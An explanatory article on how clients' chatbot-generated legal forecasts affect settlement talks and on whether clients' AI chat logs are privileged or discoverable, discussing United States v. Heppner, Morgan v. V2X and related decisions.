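American lawyers say that clients increasingly arrive with a chatbot's opinion of their case. "ChatGPT is telling them 'You got a killer case,'" said Dave Jochnowitz, a partner at Outten & Golden, in Axios' *AI legal advice is driving lawyers bananas* (2026). S. Randall Hood, a personal injury lawyer in South Carolina, told Axios that clients stop believing their lawyer when the lawyer's answer differs from the chatbot's. The lawyers interviewed by Law360 described clients' use of AI as a barrier to settlement, partly because it introduces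 unrealistic expectations and inaccurate or irrelevant case law.

*AI Legal Misinformation Is Hurting Injury and Bankruptcy Clients*, a practitioner's article from Bloomberg Government, suggests that chatbots often draw on headline verdicts and unusually high settlements, so an injured person may overvalue an ordinary claim and reject a fair offer. This would be a selection effect, since newspapers seldom report routine, modest settlements.

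These are individual accounts, and nobody seems to have measured how often chatbots raise clients' expectations or prevent settlements. Lawyers notice the clients who argue, but may never learn that a client accepted a sensible offer after consulting a chatbot. Lawyers also have a commercial interest in the subject, and their forecasts tend to be too optimistic, so a client who disagrees with a lawyer isn't necessarily unrealistic.

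Dismissing what a chatbot told the client is a poor way to start. A practitioner warned in North Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2026) that clients become upset when told that the information doesn't fit their case, especially if the lawyer gets defensive about AI. By then they have already imagined the result. According to the article, most of these clients have little experience of the law and want to understand their problem, not avoid using a lawyer.

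A better response is to check the client's forecast in the same way as the firm's own. Suppose the builder says that a chatbot gave him an 85% chance. The solicitor asks what he told it and learns that he described the extra work and the signed site instruction, but left out the defendant's denial that it had agreed to pay and his site manager's email. The solicitor can then explain that the 85% was for a stronger case than his. Zhang and colleagues' test of incomplete accounts supports this explanation.

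The solicitor should also look up any case the chatbot cited and tell the client if its answer contains a good point. If the client remains unconvinced, the solicitor could enter a neutral account of both sides into the firm's secure tool and go through the result with him. A lower percentage from a second chatbot may be no more reliable than the first figure, so the exercise is useful mainly for showing how much the answer depends on the facts supplied. The client is still entitled to refuse the offer, and if he wants to, the solicitor should confirm in writing what it would cost to lose.

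### Are the client's chats privileged?

In the United States, a client shouldn't assume that conversations with a public chatbot are private. The leading decision against protecting them is Rakoff (2026), in the criminal case *United States v. Heppner*. Bradley Heppner, a company executive who knew he was under investigation for fraud, used Claude to prepare reports about his possible defence and later shared them with his lawyers. FBI agents found about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude, and prosecutors asked the court for permission to use them.

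Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. Judge Rakoff held that the privilege didn't apply because Claude isn't a lawyer and because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on users' conversations and disclose them to third parties. Heppner's lawyers also hadn't told him to use Claude. He later sent them the documents, but sending an unprivileged document to a lawyer doesn't make it privileged.

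Heppner also relied on the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Judge Rakoff rejected this argument too, because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents didn't reveal his lawyers' strategy at the time. The judge left open whether the result would differ if a lawyer directed the client to use the tool, in which case the tool "might arguably" resemble an expert working for the lawyer.

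Judges in civil cases have been more protective. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (Dominguez Braswell, 2026), a federal magistrate judge in Colorado held that the work product doctrine covered a self-represented claimant's use of AI to prepare his case, though he had to reveal which tool he used (Kirkland & Ellis, 2026). A federal court in Michigan had reached a similar result in *Warner v. Gilbarco* the month before.

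The difference is partly due to the rules. According to Mondaq's *Are Your Conversations With AI Shielded From Discovery?*, the federal civil rule protects material prepared by a party as well as by a lawyer, whereas courts in criminal cases have focused on protecting lawyers' thinking. The two civil courts also rejected the idea that giving information to an AI company automatically ends the protection, and asked instead whether the disclosure made the opponent substantially more likely to get the material. In *Assini v. Hayward*, decided in June, a New York state court adopted the Colorado reasoning.

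Neither *Morgan* nor *Warner* settles the position of a client who has a lawyer. Such a client can rely on the wording of the civil rule, but Mondaq expects courts to be more sceptical about whether the client was using AI to prepare for litigation. In June, a Texas business court also largely protected a party's ChatGPT conversations but imposed some disclosure duties, according to *What Happens In AI Tools Doesn't Stay In AI Tools* (2026) by Duane Morris, which acted for one of the parties. Baker Botts' *Are Your Conversations With Claude Discoverable?* (2026) concludes that courts are applying established doctrines rather than creating special rules for AI, so the result will depend on who used the tool, why, and under what terms.

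A client can also lose privilege over the lawyer's advice by sharing it with a chatbot. Judge Rakoff said that even if some of what Heppner typed into Claude came from privileged conversations with his lawyers, he had waived the privilege by sharing it. If the builder pasted the solicitor's letter into a public chatbot in New York and asked whether to accept £240,000, the defendant could argue that it was entitled to read the letter, including the forecast that he had only a 54% chance. National Law Review's *How Not to Use AI with Your Lawyer* (2026) notes that clients often upload legal memos to get a plain-English summary. A lawyer who writes the advice in plain English removes much of the reason to do this.

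English law is less developed on this point, and no English court seems to have decided whether a client's own conversations with a chatbot about a dispute are privileged. The Upper Tribunal has said that uploading client letters to an open tool waives privilege, but that remark concerned what lawyers upload and, as DAC Beachcroft point out, did not decide the appeal. According to Capital Law's *AI and waiver of legal professional privilege*, the tribunal distinguished open tools from business products whose contracts protect confidentiality.

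At the first meeting, before there is any advice to paste, the lawyer should warn the client not to put the firm's letters, the lowest acceptable offer or doubts about a witness into a public chatbot. Clients who have already done so must not delete the conversation. Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026) explains that American courts generally treat prompts and answers like other electronic records, so a party must keep the relevant ones once the duty to preserve evidence begins. A party that relies on a chatbot's output in a court filing may also have to hand over the prompts behind it, and the builder's prompts could show that he got his 85% by leaving out the email.
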